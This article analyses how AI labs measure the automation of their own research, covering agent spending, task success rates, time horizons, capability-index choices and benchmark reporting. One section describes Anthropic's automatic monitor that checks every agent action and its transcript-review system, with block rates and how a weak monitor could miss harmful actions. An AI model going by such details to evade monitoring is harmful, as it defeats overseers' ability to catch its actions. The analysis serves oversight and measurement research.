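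Such a share does not translate directly into a gain in productivity. If AI writes 80% of the code and people write the rest at their old speed, the lab produces five times as much code, but its productivity rises fivefold only if it needed all the extra code and each line is worth as much as before. In another post, Redwood Research guesses that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader questioned this because the post counted only code committed to relevant repositories, the shared stores in which teams keep their work. The objection is fair, since code that a team keeps has usually passed some kind of check, but useful code can still be minor, such as an extra test or a tidier chart.

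Another limit is human code review, which became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a team's reviewers can check 100 changes a week, and agents now write 80 of the 100 changes that people used to write. AI's share of merged changes has risen from zero to 80%, but the team still merges 100 a week. Its engineers have more time for other things, which may be valuable, but AI's share of the code doesn't measure that.

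Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), suggests that output did grow. The company produced more code per person as agents spread, and the same employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following individuals over time is better evidence than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways. But people may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it, and more code per person is not the same as faster research.

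### Agents, monitors and computing power

Anthropic published the index alongside figures on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Wilmers and colleagues report that in the same month, interactive agents ran for six times as many hours as employees worked. Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, this ratio measures running time, not results.

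An automatic monitor checks every action by agents on the platform before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month. The rate seems tiny partly because each decision is a small part of a task. If an agent makes 100 decisions per task, the monitor blocks about one decision every 470 tasks.

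A low rate could also result from either good agents or a poor monitor. If 10,000 of the billion decisions were harmful, at least half of the blocks were false alarms. If 100,000 were harmful, the monitor missed at least three-quarters of them. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor caught.

A second system examines transcripts, the records of what agents did, afterwards. It looks for immediate threats and for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts, or one to two in every 1,000, for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. Those rates imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which the system sends people roughly one in every one to two million.

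People could not read all of their agents' output. According to Wilmers and colleagues, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to do so. Many people now build tools to keep track of agents instead. At AL4, "a human supervises" can therefore mean that an engineer approves a repair after checking the result carefully, but without reading most of the steps that led to it.

Anthropic also reported that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. These figures cover safety work in general, as a share of research computing only, but Ghaffary describes them as the share of the company's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring".

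Anthropic considers the estimates conservative and notes that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on people's time. A single week is also a small sample. For example, if safety uses 6 units out of 100 and the lab starts a training run that needs another 50, safety's share falls to 4% without any cut to safety work.

### Anthropic's case for publishing

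The measurements appeared five days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic argues that the public needs better information while the world considers a slowdown, and that society should decide how to use that information. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley reports, and suggests that it could become an important means of controlling the pace of AI development. An automation level is much harder to verify because it depends on a judgement about who directed the work.

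Anthropic wants other labs to publish comparable figures regularly, but it concedes that no standard method exists. Another lab might report 40% because it had handed more work to AI, or only because it had split its work into smaller items or used a more generous rater. OpenAI's scoreboard uses Epoch AI's research phases but measures how often agents finish tasks, so its percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

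Outside evaluators could help with both problems. Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams and to have them monitor these measurements, among other things. With that access, they could rate a sample of the original records themselves. If several labs gave access to the same evaluators, they could apply the same rules to each lab's work.

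## How do OpenAI and Google measure what agents finish on their own?

OpenAI estimates how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them, whereas Anthropic rates how much of its research Claude leads. OpenAI has published the results in two *Research acceleration* reports, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI" (6 September 2026) and "The jagged frontier" (18 November). The second estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but for one period only.

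OpenAI's November report divides AI research into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include coding agents, data, human labour and computing power. The process is the research itself, and the outputs are improvements in what models can do. Spending on agents, one of the most widely reported figures, is an input. A lab can double an input and gain nothing, for example if the extra agents repeat one another's work.

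| Figure | How OpenAI obtains it | Latest published value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent spending per researcher | Values the tokens (small units of text) that agents process at the prices outside customers pay | $2,400 a day for the median researcher in October |
| Agent-workdays per researcher | Adds up the agents' running time and divides it by eight hours | 5.7 per calendar day |
| Task length | Estimates how long a person would take | Bands, such as two to four hours |
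| Success without human help | Has an AI classifier judge how agents' tasks turned out | 46% for two to four hours, 35% for four to eight hours |
| Experiments per researcher | Counts experiments per "active experimenter" | A record high in August |
| Staff survey | Asks 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months | Median answers of 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power |

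### Agent spending and running time

In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day. That rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson for Epoch AI, estimates the recent trend with a method that lets the growth rate change at certain dates. The latest monthly rise was 62%, less than the doubling in the title.

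These amounts are calculated at list prices, which OpenAI does not have to pay, so they are not what the agents cost the company. They also depend on which model people use. If staff switch to a model that costs twice as much per token and use the same number of tokens, their calculated spending doubles even if the agents do no more work.

Some news reports missed these distinctions. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* describes the $2,400 as the company's average cost per researcher, but it is the median. The average must be higher. OpenAI puts the 90th percentile at $23,000 a day, so the top tenth of researchers alone add at least $2,300 to the average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says researchers are "burning up to $23,000 a day", but a tenth of them used that much or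 more.

OpenAI also claims that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. Use at the 90th percentile rose from about seven times the median in September to nearly ten times in October. But the September report's round figures for August, $7,000 at the 90th percentile and $600 at the median, give a ratio of almost twelve, so the relative gap may have narrowed between August and October.

The running-time figures are harder to compare because OpenAI changed the unit. In September, it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of running time. That total includes subagents, which other agents start. The November figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi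 la* (2026).

The average of 5.7 per calendar day includes weekends. If researchers work five days out of seven, it amounts to about eight per working day. The increase since August is then more than 150%, rather than the 84% obtained by comparing 3.1 and 5.7 directly. On average, each researcher has almost two agents running around the clock.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports an even larger multiple, a 124-fold rise since December in "output" for the typical research employee. The figure appears in a passage about usage, so "output" presumably means text that agents generated, not research. The median researcher had used agents only modestly at the start of the year, and growth from a small base produces large multiples.

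The September report also covers computing power. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Across the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of graphics processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

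OpenAI did not publish the absolute amounts, but these percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the processors in those workloads. They also suggest that restricting a single model may do little to slow a lab's overall research, because staff find other uses for the hardware. OpenAI argues that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where the computing power freed by such restrictions goes.

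### How a task comes to count as a success

For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that sorts agents' tasks by outcome. The company left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. It also dropped any point on the chart that was based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out unclear cases can change the result a good deal. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Unclear cases are probably not a random sample, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is sound.

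METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), basing it on 170 prepared tasks. OpenAI uses real requests from researchers instead, which are better evidence of what agents do at work. But OpenAI estimates how long a person would have taken, and some requests may be too vague for anyone to complete.

The estimates of length and success may also influence each other. A bug can look harder when an agent struggles with it for hours than when an agent fixes it in five minutes. If the classifier is given the agent's work when it estimates length, it may label too many failures as long tasks and too many successes as short ones. OpenAI could avoid this by having the classifier estimate length from the request alone.

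Grading is difficult even for people. According to TechRadar's report on the November study, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take researchers substantial effort to correct. A classifier may miss the same mistakes the agent missed, particularly if the two are similar models.

The reports also treat human help differently. In September, OpenAI counted a task as successful even if a researcher had stepped in, but reported these interventions separately. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. The main figures in November are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

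If agents finish 60 of 100 tasks, but a person intervenes in 33 of those 60, the success rate is 60% by the first definition and 27% by the second. The September and November figures therefore can't be combined into a single trend, but the November report has its own series from March to October. It also includes new breakdowns by type of work, a staff survey and researchers' accounts of where the main ideas came from.

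### Which tasks agents finish

For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about as many percentage points, from a higher start.

Success rates varied at least as much by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of those that involved answering technical questions. The rate was 35% for launching training runs and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. It was lowest, at 25%, for inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

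Part of this difference may come from how easy it is to succeed at each task. An agent that watches a healthy training run and reports no problem is right, even if it would have missed a fault. If most runs are healthy, a high success rate for monitoring is weak evidence of how well agents catch faults. Serving code, by contrast, has to work with a large existing system, so a small error can make the whole task fail.

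The variation also affects the trend, because researchers hand over different tasks as models improve. Suppose agents always finish 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 5% of all tasks in March to 43% in October, and the rest are serving tasks, overall success rises from 23% to 46% even though the agents haven't improved.

A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI's September data suggest some change in that direction. Between January and August, agent use grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two types of work with the highest success rates in November. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement.

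Changes in the tasks researchers delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would lower the success rate if the models stayed the same. To separate this effect from changes in the models, OpenAI could run each new model on a fixed sample of old tasks, or recalculate every month's success rate using March's mix of tasks.

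### Why the 80% horizon barely moves

OpenAI's success rates are enough to calculate a rough time horizon for its agents. METR calculates time horizons by assuming that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. The simplest version is a straight line fitted to the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

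log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% gives log-odds of 0, and 80% gives 1.39. OpenAI reports ranges of task length, so each range needs a midpoint. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 2.83 hours for the two-to-four-hour range and twice that, 5.66 hours, for the four-to-eight-hour range.

In March, the log-odds of success were −1.21 at 2.83 hours and −1.90 at 5.66 hours, a fall of 0.69 for each doubling of task length. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% success rate, and reaching them from −1.21 takes 1.74 halvings of task length (1.21 ÷ 0.69, before rounding). This shortens 2.83 hours to about 51 minutes, the 50% horizon. The same steps give the other values in the table.

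| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2.83 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 5.66 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold and at that rate would take about 19 months to double. Both results come from the same four percentages, so how fast progress looks depends on the chosen success rate.

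The horizons differ because the October line is flatter. Agents' odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, so success now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. It also rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so the line reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

This is an extrapolation from two points, and the 80% result is especially fragile. At sixteen minutes, it is about a tenth of the shorter midpoint, far outside the range of the data. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the line would be steeper and the calculated 80% horizon would rise to 28 minutes. But a worse result on long tasks is not evidence that agents are more reliable on short ones. Success rates for tasks of a few minutes would be much better evidence.

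Which horizon matters depends on how much a failure would set the work back. If a researcher can check a result in a minute and try again, an agent with a 50% success rate may save a lot of time. An agent that changes a large training run overnight needs to be far more reliable, because a mistake could waste days of computing power.

### Google's chart

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new frontier model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence on 30 September. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, describes a chart from the release as very similar to OpenAI's, though it covers a single period. Naam calculates that agents at Google succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

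The chart covers one period, so it shows how well agents did then but not how fast they are improving. A second chart made the same way a few months later would be more informative than a more detailed version of the first.

Naam's equivalent figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, but this does not show that OpenAI's agents are better, because he raised the figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Engineers at the two companies also give their agents different work in different software. The 16 minutes matches the two-point line's result for October, but this is weak support for either number because the line includes no such adjustment.

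### The claim to have an automated research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had set the goal the previous autumn, with a deadline of September 2026.

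OpenAI also defined the intern and decided that it had succeeded, "according to our measurements". It did not name a test that the system had to pass or a success rate that it had to reach. The longest tasks OpenAI discusses in the report are four to eight hours long, and most successes on those needed human intervention.

The claim could still be true. An intern works under direction, so the definition allows for interventions. It also requires only that a system "can carry out" some tasks that take days, which is a much weaker standard than usually carrying them out. If one extends the October line to tasks of 24 hours, or three working days, agents would succeed without help about 17% of the time. That estimate is as rough as the 80% horizon, but it shows how a system could meet the definition and still be unreliable.

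AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on less well-defined problems. For the test, the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and model use to answer them.

The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

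Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the agents' failures were largely due to poor judgement. Well-defined tasks require less judgement, so an agent could fail this test and still be a useful intern at OpenAI. OpenAI's harder goal is an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to build by March 2028.

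### What researchers say they would give up

In a survey included in its November report, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount in one question and 30% of its computing power in another.

A team that considers 60 people with agents as good as 100 without them is estimating that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (100 ÷ 60). The answer about computing power implies that agents make each unit of it about 1.4 times as useful. Both numbers are estimates rather than measured speed-ups, and nobody had to give up a colleague or a processor to make them. A team that has organised its work around agents would also lose time at first if the agents were taken away, even if it had managed well without them a year earlier.

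Infobae mentions a smaller poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to help from a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a similar comparison to define "High" for self-improvement, so the researchers may think their model has reached that level. But they might prefer the model because it is available at any hour, and their preference does not measure its effect on research.

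OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas for its recent models came from. Pretraining staff, who work on the first and largest stage of training, said all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

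These accounts rely on memory, and people may give themselves too much credit for an idea that emerged in conversation. But they cover the choice of what to work on, which success rates leave out because they are measured on tasks somebody has already chosen. OpenAI's classification of agent use, like Anthropic's index, may give too little weight to decisions that take few words. High-level planning makes up very little of the text agents produce, and its share could stay small even if agents came to do much of the planning.

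### More experiments and fewer requests for help

Some evidence that OpenAI's research process is changing doesn't depend on an AI grader or staff opinion. Researchers now post fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues with failed experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Agents have probably taken over some of this support, which would free the people who used to provide it for other work.

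In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. If "active" means that someone ran at least one experiment, this average can rise when people who run few experiments stop running any. For example, if one person runs ten experiments and another runs two, the average is six. If the second person stops, the average rises to ten, although the lab runs fewer experiments.

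More experiments are useful only if they lead to better models. OpenAI tracks model improvement with its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It does not claim that agents alone caused the rise in experiments. Its available computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, so researchers could probably have run more experiments in 2026 even without agents.

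## How is a lab's capability trend drawn, and which choices change it?

To draw a capability trend, a lab combines each model's benchmark results into one score, plots the scores by date and fits a line through the best ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI all use versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this. Whoever draws the line must choose where it starts and ends, which models count and what scale to use. Each choice can change how much progress appears to accelerate, even when everyone agrees on the test results.

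### How many benchmarks become one score

A single benchmark distinguishes models well only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks and links them through models tested on several of them, much as two exams can be compared if some students sat both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the approach and proposes, among other uses, detecting the kind of rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause.

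Each model has a capability (C), and each benchmark has a difficulty (D) and a slope (α). Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with a logistic function:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a benchmark's items are all equally hard, this is also the model's chance of solving any one of them. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases from there. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

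Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that fit the whole table of results. It uses only the scores, not a model's release date, developer or training compute. To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The formula depends only on differences between C and D, so Epoch AI has to choose the numbers on the scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a single score or slope means nothing by itself, but comparisons between scores or between slopes are meaningful. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 170, every rate would double and every acceleration would stay the same.

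Epoch AI estimates all models' scores together, so new results can change old scores. In its data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 153.99 to 152.03. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.31 to 153.06. Both gaps were within the margins of error, and the earlier analysis also included some older models. Still, a reader who compares scores from two editions may mistake such revisions for progress.

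A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It instead estimates four abilities for each test-taker. A single trend line has the same problem if some skills improve faster than others. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed acceleration, and all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

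### Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions

Anthropic built AECI by adapting Epoch AI's code. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of independent notes, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have been run on both kinds of benchmark, so the link between the public and internal results is weak. AECI scores look like scores on Epoch AI's own scale but aren't directly comparable with them. Claude Opus 5 is 6.6 points above Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's scale and about nine points above it on Anthropic's, though the second figure relies on an Opus 4.6 score that a forum author read off a graph.

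Questions in a lab's internal tests are less likely to have leaked into training data, and the lab can make them harder when public tests become too easy. It can also use internal tests to score models it has not released. But outsiders can't see which skills these tests cover. If a lab tests mostly what it also trains for, its index will rise faster than a broader one would.

OpenAI's rate is 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's figure also comes from an internal index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's caution that its models score higher on this version than on the original. That affects the rate only if the advantage changes over time, because adding three points to every OpenAI model's score, for example, would raise the trend line without changing its slope.

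The different start dates are enough to explain the gap between the two rates. Epoch AI fits a straight line to models that set a new record on release. Applying the same method to Epoch AI's public scores, but starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives a rise of 16.7 points a year, almost the same as OpenAI's 16.4. The match may be partly luck, because OpenAI's report came out months after the last model in this calculation and may count different models. Even so, OpenAI's figure is not, on its own, a sign that the company is improving faster than the industry or that its tests overstate its progress.

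### Several rates from the same scores

Even with a fixed start date, the rate depends on how you measure it. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for the eight record-setting models from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

| Method | Points per year |
|---|---|
| Fit a straight line to all eight models | 16.7 |
| Divide the gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 by the time between their releases | 14.9 |
| Divide the same gain by the time from GPT-5 to the end of August 2026 | 11.7 |

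The fitted line is steepest because GPT-5 Pro, the second record-setter, barely improved on GPT-5, which pulls down the left end of the line. The second method uses only the first and last models, and it ends on the day the last one set a record, so it leaves out the wait for the next record. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and still held the record in Epoch AI's data nearly three months later. The third method includes that wait, but its figure would rise as soon as a better model appeared.

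The choice of method also affects how much the trend appears to accelerate. A fitted line rises by 14.0 points a year from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to GPT-5, and by 16.7 points a year afterwards, which is 1.2 times as fast. The second method gives rates of 14.8 and 14.9, so it shows almost no acceleration. The two periods contain only six and eight models, which is too few to tell which result is right.

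More frequent releases can look like faster progress too, since each new record adds a point to the graph. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with the data prepared in four ways, one of which fills in the days between records along a straight line, and the broad findings held up. Epoch AI also tried eight types of curve and tested how well each predicted later scores. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on the three measures where progress sped up. Several other curves did almost as well, including some that keep getting steeper, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

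### Break date, baseline and unreleased models

An acceleration figure compares the rate of progress after a break date with the rate in an earlier baseline period. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which are an extreme example of how the break date can change the result. With the break at Opus 4.5, the company's rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

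The earlier rate is nearly the same in both cases. The recent rate more than doubles because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio mostly reflects one unusually strong model. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend line, but it didn't affect the ratio because it didn't set a record.

The table shows how each choice affects the trend for an invented lab. The lab's best public model scores 100 in January 2023, 106 in January 2024, 118 in January 2025, 130 in January 2026 and 142 in July 2026. The first row is the starting point, and every other row changes one thing about it.

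| Choice | Earlier rate | Recent rate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in January 2026, baseline from January 2024 | 12 | 24 | 2.0x |
| Break in January 2025 | 12 | 16 | 1.3x |
| Baseline from January 2023 | 10 | 24 | 2.4x |
| Include an unreleased model that scores 145 in July 2026 | 12 | 30 | 2.5x |
| Count every point above 130 as 1.5 points | 12 | 36 | 3.0x |

None of these choices is dishonest, and someone could defend each of them. They still produce anything from a mild speed-up to a tripling.

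Unreleased models are the hardest to treat fairly. Leaving them out hides a lab's latest progress, which may matter most. But including them usually mixes two kinds of date, because the lab dates an unreleased model by when it finished it, while outsiders usually date older models by their release. This makes recent progress look faster than it was. If the lab in the example releases the 145-point model in October, its recent rate by release date is 20 points a year and the acceleration is 1.7x, not 2.5x. Dating every model by when the lab finished it would solve the problem, but only the lab can do that.

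The best baseline depends on what one wants to know. Epoch AI found that the rate of progress rose 1.85-fold in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals are 1.3x to 3.1x for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. When Epoch AI fits separate lines to non-reasoning and reasoning models, it gets 6 and 14 points a year, a ratio of about 2.3. One reason the ratios differ is that separate lines allow for a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived, while the first method required the two lines to meet.

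Both comparisons include the arrival of reasoning models, which happened before agents did much of the labs' research. A baseline that starts in September 2024 excludes most of that change, and on Epoch AI's public scores it gives only 1.0x to 1.2x. This baseline is better for judging whether agents now speed up research, but it is short and covers the whole industry, so it might not show acceleration at a single lab. METR's 1.9x estimate for Anthropic uses a break in October 2025, as thezvi reports, and includes internal models that Epoch AI could not score.

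### What the scale assumes

The last row of the invented example stretches only the top of the scale, which leaves every ranking unchanged. A model that had 142 points is still ahead of one that had 130, but the gap between them grows from 12 points to 18. This raises the recent rate but not the earlier one, so the acceleration increases. Multiplying the whole scale by 1.5 would have left the acceleration at 2.0x, because both rates would have grown by the same factor.

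The ECI is supposed to rule this out, so that a ten-point gain is as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110. But this holds only if the logistic formula describes easy and hard benchmarks equally well. Benchmark results show fairly directly which of two models is better, but the estimate of how much better comes from the formula, and an acceleration figure depends on that estimate.

How much a trend appears to accelerate depends on the unit. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every four months. A one-hour horizon would grow to seven hours after one year and 49 after two. The index would rise by 14 points each year, an acceleration of 1x, while the time horizon would rise by six hours and then 42, an acceleration of 7x. Both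 descriptions are correct, but a headline that reports only the second will sound much more alarming.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for tracking a different quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's published figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. They then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2.

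On the ECI, GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4. The ECI and perplexity disagree because OpenAI calculates perplexity after pretraining, before the later training that turned its models into reasoning models. An acceleration based on perplexity would be enormous, simply because the earlier rate was close to zero. A lab can't easily improve its perplexity score by preparing for particular tests, which is an advantage. But perplexity misses much of what makes a model useful, and scores are hard to compare between labs that divide text into pieces differently. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

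### Choices in release tables

An index is reliable only if the benchmark results that go into it are, and some of these come from the tables that labs publish with new models. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 50% on WeirdML. By Epoch AI's formula, the first result implies an ECI of 150 and the second only 145.4. A lab that publishes only the first can make its model look almost five points stronger than the second result implies, without stating anything false. To limit such cherry-picking, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and includes results from independent leaderboards, whether or not they are flattering. It acknowledges that labs can still train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

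The test set-up can matter more than the choice of test. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which works the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The higher score shows what Astra can do with software built for it, but if a graph combined it with rivals' standard scores, an advantage that came from the harness would appear to come from the model.

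A lab can also choose how to score tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer, it can give partial credit or count only fully completed tasks. An agent that completes eight of the ten steps in every task would score 80% with partial credit and zero without it. Partial credit shows progress that full scoring misses, but an employer who needs a finished spreadsheet will care more about the full score. If a trend switches from one rule to the other, it will show a jump that doesn't come from any change in the models.

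Labs also stop reporting some benchmarks, often with good reason. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in other well-known benchmarks, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of another.

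Faulty questions limit how high a model can honestly score, so progress near the top can seem to stall. Dropping the test removes that distortion but also ends the longest comparison with older models. Readers can't easily tell whether a lab dropped a test because it was broken or because a rival was ahead. Publishing the audit, as OpenAI did, helps. Reporting the old test alongside its replacement for a few releases would help more.

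Labs sometimes publish unfavourable results. OpenAI's release table for GPT-6 Astra included Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions on which rival models were ahead. OpenAI also published a perplexity graph that reflected poorly on several years of pretraining. Such cases make selective reporting less certain, but including a famous benchmark is weak evidence of candour because readers would notice if it were missing.

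### Testing in private and publishing the best

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) audited the leaderboard, using a sample of its contests to identify models that companies were testing under temporary names. It found that some companies could test several private variants at once without having to publish the results, and that only certain companies seemed to know they could do this. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and may have tested more, since the count covered only the main leaderboard.

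Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Every rating contains some random error, and the highest of several has usually benefited from luck. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is ten points, the best of two equal variants will score about six points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues ran simulations of this kind and found that companies' parallel testing could plausibly explain why the top-ranked model changed so quickly.

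Some of the gain from testing variants is real, because the variants differ and voters prefer some of them. More votes after release also reduce the role of luck. But readers can't know how many attempts preceded the published score. This matters because a top position after one attempt is better evidence of a strong model than the same position after 27.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the study, saying it contained inaccuracies. They argued that a company isn't treated unfairly when another submits more models, since any company may submit more. This answers the complaint about fairness better than the statistical one, because the published scores would still be too high if every company tested 27 variants. Several of the researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since they worked at Cohere, a smaller AI company that competes on the same leaderboard.

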